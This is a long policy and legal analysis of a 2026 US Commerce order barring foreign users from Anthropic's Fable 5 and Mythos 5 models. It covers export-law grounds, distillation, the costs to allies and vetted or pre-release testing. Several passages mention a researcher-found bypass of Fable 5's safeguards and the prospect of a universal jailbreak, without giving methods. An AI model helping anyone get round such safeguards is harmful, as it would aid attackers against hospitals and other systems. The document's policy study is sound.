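An "is informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security takes effect at once, while federal agencies normally have to propose a rule and invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before writing a broader public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions letters to the chip designer Nvidia as recently as 2025. Lutnick used the same kind of letter in June but applied it to every foreign person in the world.

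He cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Secretary may start with interim controls, for example by "informing a person that a license is required for export". But section 4817 limits this power to technologies that several government departments have identified together, in a process that includes a public comment period. The departments must also consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether controls would limit its spread.

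Kessler told Congress in July that no review across departments had taken place. Unless the departments had identified models like Fable 5 earlier, Lutnick seems to have skipped a step. Lutnick could reply that an interim control would do little good if it had to wait for months of comments.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which does not require this process. The bureau may demand a licence for any item under its authority if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with a group of heavily restricted countries.

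Section 744.22 covers the intelligence and reconnaissance units of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, so it excludes most of the attackers in the threat reports. A different section covers other government intelligence services, which would include China's Ministry of State Security, and neither section covers ordinary criminals. A ransomware gang with a jailbroken model might do as much damage to a hospital as the GRU would, but that threat does not justify using section 744.22.

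The order was also much wider than this ground suggests. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about military intelligence. The regulation covers the listed countries' military intelligence units "wherever located", and an account opened in Singapore may serve a user in China. This would justify checking customers in other countries, but it is a poor reason to cut off a German hospital or a British researcher on Anthropic's own staff. They also had little reason to expect a licence, because the bureau reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

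Section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but only after the departments have identified the technology. A control under Section 744.22 can take effect immediately, but only for a short list of countries. Lutnick's order was both worldwide and immediate, and citing the two sections together probably would not give him both powers.

### Whether the model is controlled technology

The export regulations cover physical goods, software and technology, and define technology roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights fit this definition best. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". In January 2025 the Biden administration added certain weights to the list of controlled items, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The regulations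 may still cover those weights, because section 744.22 also applies to unlisted items.

Lutnick, however, put the licence requirement on the models themselves. Mayer Brown writes that Commerce had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify any other controlled item that people would need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. (The regulations' definition of technology does mention "models", but the word was already there in 1996.)

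A control on the weights alone would hardly have affected the public. As Rozenshtein points out, it would have reached Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers whom the company needed to fix the jailbreak. Under the partial exemption of 26 June, as quoted by Axios, these employees could work on the less guarded version of the model but not the more guarded one for four days.

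The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument would have been awkward for the company because, if users receive only answers, Anthropic has not distributed the software to them, however many users it has.

### Whether an answer releases the model

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, sending an item abroad is an export, while a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology, or when someone passes the technology on in speech or writing. An engineer who shows a foreign colleague the design of a controlled jet engine has released technology, but carrying a foreign passenger on the plane is not a release, because the passenger learns nothing about how to build the engine.

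Asking Fable 5 a question is more like using a technology than receiving it. Harvard Law Review notes that users never see the weights, the architecture or the source code, and that the bureau said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

The bureau had also given three opinions on cloud computing, all of them unhelpful to Lutnick. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that a company renting out computing power is not exporting anything, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology, and that it does not have to ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 the bureau dealt with foreign IT staff at cloud companies. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered programs that people use online without downloading. A foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets the results back, and the bureau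 concluded that no software had been exported. This is close to what happens when someone in Toronto uses Fable 5.

These opinions matter more because there was little other guidance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) observed that the regulations did not directly discuss the cloud. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the June order came out.

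The opinions still leave the government some room to treat online use as an export. The bureau warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and in 2014 it wrote that there "may be export of technology" even where there is no export of software. National Law Review took this as a warning to cloud companies, since technology can consist of instructions or technical advice. The warning may apply more to language models, which write new instructions on request, than to the cloud companies of 2014, which mostly processed what their customers sent them.

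The regulations also require a company to get permission before sharing passwords or other "access information" if it knows that doing so will release controlled technology or software to someone who isn't allowed to have it. But a Claude password lets a customer use the model without giving them a copy of it.

### Whether copying changes the answer

Commerce could argue that remote access amounts to a release because users can distil the model. Harvard Law Review counters this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The rule on deemed exports covers source code "but not object code", even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reverse-engineer source code from object code. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release merely because someone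 might use them to distil the model.

The comparison is good but imperfect. It applies only to foreign persons inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can be an export. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges also suggest that distillation happens in practice. But distillation produces a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities, and it never recovers the original weights. Reverse engineering often gets closer to the original.

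Even if 151 million exchanges amounted to a release, a single exchange would not. A hospital in Berlin that asks Fable 5 to summarise a report is not copying the model. The distillation argument might therefore support requiring a licence for bulk use by rival laboratories, but the June order covered every foreign user, however little they used the model.

### The government's better arguments

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of capability, with civilian and military uses, that they exist to govern. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. The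 difference may not matter much to a hacker in Minsk, who doesn't need the model's weights if Fable 5 writes the attack. This is a strong reason for Congress to regulate access, but it does not show that Congress has already done so.

Rozenshtein suggests avoiding the release problem by looking at the individual answers instead of the model. If an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, then the answer may itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic plainly releases it by sending it to a user. This theory also fits the government's reported fear that a jailbroken Fable 5 would write attack tools.

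Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter targeted the models and did not mention individual answers or which controlled items those answers might help develop. It adds that an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access. Many answers would also fall outside the theory because they contain only public information, as some of Amazon's examples may have.

| What happens | Is it an export? | Why |
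|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Canada | Probably | The model itself leaves the country |
| A foreign employee in San Francisco works on the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | The employee has access to the technology itself |
| The Canadian engineer in Seattle asks Fable 5 to tidy up a letter | Probably not | The answer does not reveal the model |
| A user in Minsk gets new, working attack code | Possibly | The answer may be controlled technology |
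| The user in Minsk has an account but has asked nothing | Probably not | The bureau does not treat potential access as a release |

To justify banning all foreign use because a few of the model's answers are controlled, the government needs to show that no narrower measure would stop those answers. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce would have to defend the ban as a preventive measure, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point the two sides disputed. The legal argument therefore depends on the same evidence as the security argument. A broad preventive order would have been much easier to defend if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak than if it had found a way to make Fable 5 repair code.

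The Bureau of Industry and Security also has some power over services that are not exports. Its 2009 opinion noted that a US company may need a licence for any service that it knows will directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) further limited what Americans may do in connection with military intelligence. Such rules suit a hosted model better than export rules do, because they restrict what the company does for a user, whether or not the model's answer counts as an export. But the 2009 restriction applies only when a company knows what its service will be used for, so it would offer little support for cutting off millions of users whose purposes the company doesn't know.

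### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January, five months before the June order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill that would bring remote access under export law (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*).

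The bill's supporters thought this power was missing. In the debate printed in Congressional Record (2026), its sponsor, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, said that under the laws as written, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" such access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the authority Lutnick used.

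The House's January 2026 vote is useful but not decisive evidence of what Congress meant when it passed the export statute in 2018. It was a vote by one chamber, eight years later, and legislators sometimes spell out a power only to remove doubt. House members were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres, though one supporter gave access to tools for offensive cyber operations as an example. Still, if Lutnick was right in June, the House had voted in January to give Commerce a power it already had.

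Even if the bill became law, it would cover only items already subject to export controls, so Commerce would still have to show that a model is subject to them. Commerce would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely effect on the economy. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the bill as being in the Senate Banking Committee in August.

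### Questions from the House and a lawsuit

Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent the House letter of 18 June. The text from Liccardo's office contains 12 questions, several of which address weak points in Lutnick's legal case. The members asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, and whether Commerce had carried out the joint review and public comment that section 4817 requires (though they cited the wrong paragraph for this requirement). They also asked whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when access could return.

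They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hear them in a classified meeting if necessary. Lutnick partly lifted the order that day, but no reply from Commerce has become public. In his July testimony, Kessler answered part of the question about joint review but did not give the members the technical evaluations they had asked for.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which the company called integral to building and running its platform. Legion argues, among other things, that the government exceeded its powers under the export statute. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S.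 order that cut Anthropic model access* reported that Anthropic was not a party to the case and that the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately comment.

Legion also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from government restrictions, as it does books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review, the export regulations lack this limit. But section 4817 bars the Secretary from using it to control technology covered by the sanctions-law exemptions. No court seems to have decided whether a model or its answers qualify, but if one accepted that they do, Lutnick would lose one of his two grounds.

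No ruling or dismissal in Legion's case has become public. The government can argue that the case has been moot since 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls. Legion can reply that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose them, and that US courts do not always dismiss a case just because the defendant has stopped the conduct it was sued over.

Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, and got Fable 5 back on sale in under three weeks. HSF Kramer takes this as a sign that cooperation can bring faster results than litigation. Negotiating was probably sensible for a company facing criminal penalties and losing sales every day, but it means Commerce could use the same legal theory against the next developer without a court having tested it.

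### The November rule on chips

The US Commerce Department has issued a rule on remote access, but it concerns advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies could otherwise use through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

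According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to get a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined power, which is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

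The rule does not require a licence for access to any AI model, and it removes the unenforced 2025 entry for model weights from the control list. Commerce avoided the legal difficulty of the June order by attaching the licence to the chips, which do cross borders, so it did not have to declare that renting computing power is an export. The restriction depends on where a customer company or its parent has its headquarters, so data centre operators do not need to know each user's nationality.

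## What restriction costs allied users and openness

Even a lawful rule that kept every attacker out could fail premise 6, which requires it to prevent more harm than it causes. The June order took Mythos 5 away from security teams that were using it for defence. It also interrupted businesses and the work of Anthropic's foreign staff, made allied governments doubt whether they could rely on American AI, and stopped outside researchers from testing the models. Nobody has published an estimate of any of these harms, so the evidence consists mainly of complaints, policy announcements and reports of who lost access.

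### Security teams without Mythos 5

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws since early April, or roughly 1,250 a week. At that rate, an 18-day stoppage would delay the discovery of about 3,000 flaws.

The real loss was probably much smaller. Anthropic wrote in the same post that the slow part of the work was now checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws. A team with a backlog of repairs can keep working while its search tool is offline, though many partners also used the model to write the repairs.

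Some partners may also have kept Mythos Preview. If most did, they lost little, because it was only modestly worse than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order did not affect its other models, but accounts of the NSA's access conflict. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites one source who thought the agency could still use earlier versions. It also reports a US official's statement that the NSA's red teams, which had used Mythos to test internal networks, no longer had it because their permission came through Glasswing.

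Losing Fable 5 probably hurt defenders even less, because its classifiers already blocked much of their work. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter against the order, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask it to find every security bug. If other models could match what Amazon got from Fable 5, as the letter claimed, defenders could use those models too. Both points weaken the signatories' complaint that the order took a valuable tool from defenders, at least for Fable 5.

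The signatories also worried about the precedent. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. Experts told Axios that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders already relied on. Anthropic briefly did this when it tightened its cyber classifier for Fable 5's return, but it had relaxed its restrictions by September. Other developers may have removed abilities without announcing it.

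### Why an ally's unfixed flaw endangers Americans

A hospital in Munich and another in Chicago may run the same operating system and much of the same open-source code. If the Munich hospital's security team finds a flaw in that code and reports it to its maintainers, the fix can protect both hospitals. If attackers find the flaw first, they can use it against both. Keeping a model from German defenders therefore reduces the number of people who could use it to find flaws in American systems.

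Anthropic chose many of its new Glasswing partners for this reason. They included companies and nonprofits that maintain code used by organisations around the world, including governments. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, but did not explain how it reached that figure.

Attacks can also spread from one country to another. In 2017, hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it reached companies around the world, including the American drug maker Merck. American companies' networks may connect to those of their suppliers and subsidiaries in allied countries.

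While the June order was in force, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months by helping both attackers and defenders move faster. The order had just cut off defenders in all five countries from Anthropic's newest models.

A defender of the order can reply that allies don't need the model themselves if American companies use it to find software flaws and share the fixes. This works fairly well for popular shared software but badly for a program that only one European power company uses, because no American team has a reason or permission to inspect it.

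Allied officials were also reluctant to depend on American goodwill. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had demanded access before Anthropic offered it to an EU body. According to The Next Web, they had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks used every day, but no European institution could see the findings.

### Which allied bodies had Mythos

Before June, British bodies were the only ones in Europe with early access, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India and Japan, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's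 security requirements first, so some may not have started using the model when the order came ten days later.

| Allied body | Before the order | During the order | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tested Mythos Preview from April | Lost any access it had to Mythos 5 | Published tests of Mythos 5 in December; did not have Mythos 5.1 in September |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Had an offer but no access | Still negotiating | Testing Mythos 5 since September; did not have Mythos 5.1 then |
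| NATO | Reportedly had access | Reportedly lost it | Listed in September as part of Glasswing |
| New Glasswing partners in allied countries | Joining from 2 June | Lost Mythos 5 if they had it | Need no US licence, but no public list shows who has access |

ENISA was not yet using Anthropic's AI when the order took effect, so it lost only the prospect of access. An ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counts ENISA among the bodies that the order cut off, but also says that Anthropic had still been discussing access with the agency days earlier.

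The order also explains only part of ENISA's wait. Anthropic made its offer around the end of May, and the European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model. The order was in force for 18 of those roughly 100 days. It may have delayed access further, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over foreign partners after Lutnick withdrew the controls. But Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports months of argument between Anthropic and the EU about the terms. ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence.

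The delay mattered because the model's lead was short. By early November, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. ENISA therefore had Mythos 5 for only about two months before attackers could download a similar model. By December, ENISA could download Kimi too, and Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.2. Neither ENISA nor AISI is publicly known to have that version.

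### Businesses and Anthropic's foreign staff

The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that hospitals and financial firms had already built the model into their work, but it named none of them. The model had been public for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and most users probably lost an improvement they had just begun to try.

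They also had substitutes. Opus 4.8 was still available, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (19 June 2026) argued that GPT-5.5 could do most of the same everyday work. It predicted only a modest short-term cost to the European economy, partly because European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. The cost would grow if the restrictions lasted and American models pulled further ahead. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government, so companies could not assume that the next substitute would be available abroad.

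The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, the American company that sued after its developers in Canada lost access. Its case shows that a rule against foreign users can also disrupt an American business.

For many companies, the main cost may be preparing for the next shutdown. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, chief executive of the software company APIContext, advised companies to treat AI models as outside dependencies, as they already do with cloud providers. That can mean paying a second supplier and checking that its model gives acceptable answers. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, said export controls on chips usually give businesses time to adjust their contracts, but the June order gave almost none. No survey has shown how much companies have spent on this.

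Anthropic's foreign employees lost Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days. AI Frontiers correctly predicted that the government would give way, arguing that Anthropic could hardly develop new models without these employees. If that is true, a lasting nationality rule would probably do much more damage than the June shutdown, unless it exempted laboratory staff, as Lutnick's letter of 26 June did for Mythos 5.

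*Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, described the restrictions on foreign developers as a major opportunity for European, Canadian and Asian companies to recruit them. But the council admitted that France had very few frontier AI jobs outside two laboratories, Mistral and AMI Labs. Anthropic has not said how many of its employees the order affected, or whether any left because of it.

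### Reactions in allied capitals

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend of 13 June asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The Next Web reported that insiders expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone instead of exempting individual countries, and that is roughly what happened.

British politicians drew different lessons. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain's national security depended on its AI capability because the military now used the best models in drones and cyber defence. In City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, Peter Kyle, the business secretary, called for faster innovation at home. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain's regulators for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

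The European Commission began assessing the effect on EU users that weekend, according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). By 25 June, EU officials had discussed access with the White House.

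National politicians were blunter. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who lead nationalist right-wing parties, joined the calls for European AI. But Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak.

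At the G7 summit in France in mid-June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. He warned of "model risk", meaning that many important systems could fail together if they all depended on one provider. Such a failure could follow a technical fault or a bankruptcy, not just a government order, and having more suppliers would reduce the risk even if they were all American.

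In India, Anthropic's second-largest market, the debate quickly turned to alternatives. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 June that people were proposing an annual fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) and urging companies to adopt open-source and Chinese models.

The dispute was still affecting relations in July. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic US senator, said she would attend the NATO summit in Ankara partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*.

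European critics often described the order as a "kill switch", a way for Washington to turn off a technology that Europe depends on. The term fairly describes the US government's power, but it is less convincing as an account of the motive, because officials had wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from Americans as well. The French council pointed out that US measures had cut people off from digital services before. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost his American services after the US government sanctioned him in 2025.

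### Sovereign AI before and after the order

Politicians in several countries used the shutdown to argue for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can develop or run without another government's permission. But much of the spending and policy in the news that summer had been planned earlier.

| Measure | Date | Connection with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund | Before the order | None; it already existed |
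| Zenith, a £36 million computer for AI research in Cambridge | Launched in June | The government had already paid for it |
| EU measures on computer chips and cloud services | Early June | The Commission announced them before the order |
| India's proposed ₹500 billion annual fund | Reported on 14 June | A response to the order, but only a proposal |
| The Commission's AI cybersecurity plan | 7 July | Came after the order, but work on it may have begun earlier |
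| The EU's secure platform for testing advanced models | Due by the end of 2026 | The EU already needed secure arrangements for Mythos |

The figures for Zenith come from the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, and the date of the Commission's plan from Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). No allied government has clearly committed new money because of the order, although the shutdown may have made existing plans easier to defend.

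European researchers disagreed about whether more money would help. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment like the one that created the aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He wanted governments to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

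Röttger seems right about the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had fallen far behind, and that Europe lacked the data centres and electricity to catch up. AI Frontiers noted that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. But an export order might override a contract, since a company has to obey its own government before it honours a promise to a foreign customer. The French council warned that the US government could order the maker of an American model to shut it down even if the model were hosted in France.

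Many users who stop trusting American companies are therefore likely to choose Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and which no government can switch off remotely. This can be a sensible choice for a German company with ordinary needs. It is a loss for US security officials because American developers cannot see misuse on those systems, and American defenders learn less about new attacks. The switch also gives Chinese developers more customers and influence, though it does not make the user dangerous. Nobody has published figures on how many customers switched because of the order, and many were already choosing Chinese models for their price.

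The United States also needs allied governments' help with other parts of its AI policy. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so American controls on chip exports to China work much better when those governments cooperate. None of them is known to have withheld cooperation over the June order.

### Outside research and scrutiny

Foreign researchers, such as AISI's testers, provide much of the public evidence about American models. Under the June order, they needed a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The shutdown also cut short tests of Fable 5 by the security firm 0DIN.

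Officials who restrict a model because of its weak safeguards may therefore learn less about those weaknesses. A permanent rule would make this worse, because there would be fewer independent checks on Anthropic's claims about its models. US agencies and American companies could still test the models, but they might have less reason to publish embarrassing results, and foreign governments would have to trust what they reported. The 18-day interruption probably had little effect, since FAR.AI published its tests of Fable 5 within about a month of the model's return.

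The French council argued more broadly that a trend against open-source AI undermines independent audits and limits access to tools for combating child abuse material and disinformation. It also suspected that large companies were exaggerating the danger of AI to keep the technology and its profits for themselves.

Companies do have that motive, but AISI and CAISI have independently confirmed that the strongest models can carry out serious attacks. The June order did not restrict open-weight models and probably made them more attractive. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that companies might stop releasing new ones. A country that relied on them would then have to keep using an ageing model or return to a foreign provider.

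### Comparing the costs with the damage from an attack

Defenders of the order can argue that these costs are small compared with the damage from one serious attack. The ban lasted 18 days, and most users had a reasonable substitute. Many experts found the restrictions understandable, according to SC Media UK, and some allied politicians, like Salla, also feared misuse. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic itself wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to the public.

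Let C be the total cost of a restriction, D the damage from a serious attack, and p the amount by which the restriction reduces the chance of that attack. The restriction is worthwhile if

pD > C

If a restriction costs $1 billion and a serious attack would cause $50 billion of damage, the restriction must cut the chance of an attack by more than two percentage points for its benefit to exceed its cost. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the cost of the June order, and the government has published no estimate of how much the order reduces the chance of an attack or how much damage an attack would cause.

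The restriction also affects p in two opposite ways, making an attack less likely by keeping the model from some attackers and more likely by leaving flaws unrepaired. If the first effect lowered the chance by three percentage points and the second raised it by two, the net reduction would be one point, and the restriction in the example would not be worth its cost. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, thought the harm to defenders would be decisive. He told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". That is true of attackers who already have other tools, but in June no freely available model matched Mythos 5.

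The June order probably did little to hinder attackers, because the bypass that prompted it seems to have given them little help. Some of the officials involved later considered the document that caused the alarm misleading, according to a Times report cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If the bypass had been a universal jailbreak, a short shutdown might have prevented enough damage to justify even serious harm to allies.

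Most of the costs ended when the models returned, but the loss of trust may last longer, because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. A month later, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice. Their foreign customers risk losing access just as suddenly.

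## Vetted access, prior testing and other narrower measures

Premise 6 also requires that no narrower measure would do as well as barring foreign users. A narrower measure can be the better choice even if it stops fewer attacks. Suppose again that a serious attack would cause $50 billion of damage. A nationality rule that cuts the chance of such an attack by three percentage points saves $1.5 billion on average, so if the rule costs $1 billion, the net gain is $500 million. A narrower measure that cuts the chance by only two points saves $1 billion on average, but if it costs $200 million, the net gain is $800 million.

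### Two versions of one model

When Project Glasswing began in early April 2026, Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Anthropic, the nonprofit Linux Foundation and ten large American companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. In June, Anthropic loosened this arrangement by selling Fable 5 to everyone and reserving Mythos 5 for some of the partners.

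By then Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic did not give the share outside the United States when it announced the expansion, and the known figures allow a wide range. The roughly 150 new partners came from more than 15 countries, so at least 15 partners, or about 8% of the total, must be foreign. If all the new partners were foreign and all the earlier ones American, the share would be 75%.

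Vetting addresses premises 4 and 5 better than a nationality rule does, because an organisation's activities and how well it protects its access are much better indicators of risk than its employees' nationalities. Vetting can clear a German hospital and should exclude a front company for Russian intelligence.

Partners can still leak access, and the risk grows with the number of partners. If each partner had an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker in during a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Officials suspected one partner, the South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. But Anthropic can close a partner's account, so such a leak does much less lasting damage than a theft of the weights.

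Vetting Mythos 5 users also does not stop anyone from jailbreaking Fable 5, the public version. A universal jailbreak would give an attacker much of what the partners have. Anthropic's original arrangement avoided this problem, but it kept the public from using the model even for ordinary programming.

A short list also leaves out most defenders. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 partners make up at most 0.1% of that group. The company planned to reach many more through its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for access to abilities that the public version blocks.

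### Testing before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June was meant to let the government test new models before their launch. Under the process described by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agencies set a threshold for hacking ability, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get the model, and may choose those partners together with the government. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. A&O Shearman calls the shorter period a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

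Trump also ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms them and helps distribute repairs. This could also help foreign users, since they run much of the same software.

On 30 June, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to give the government early access to its models. It also said its technical staff would work alongside the government's testers, and that it would give them new safeguards to check independently.

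Testing before release addresses premises 1 to 3, because it can show what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and what a bypass would add. It also means that any dispute takes place before customers depend on the model. If officials had objected to Fable 5 in May, a delay would have disappointed people but not interrupted anyone's work.

Prior testing can miss a bypass, as it did with Fable 5, which went through government testing before Amazon's researchers found one. More testing might have found it first, but nobody can test every wording of every request.

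The testing also ended without a clear decision, so the two sides could later disagree about whether the government had consented to the release. The executive order does not settle who decides. As Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out, it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or advance approval. A developer can therefore complete the full 30 days without learning whether officials will tolerate the release.

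A review also shortens the time defenders are ahead. If Anthropic had held Mythos 5 back for another 30 days, its partners would have lost about a fifth of the roughly five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. The loss is smaller if the government tests the model while the company is still running its own tests.

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

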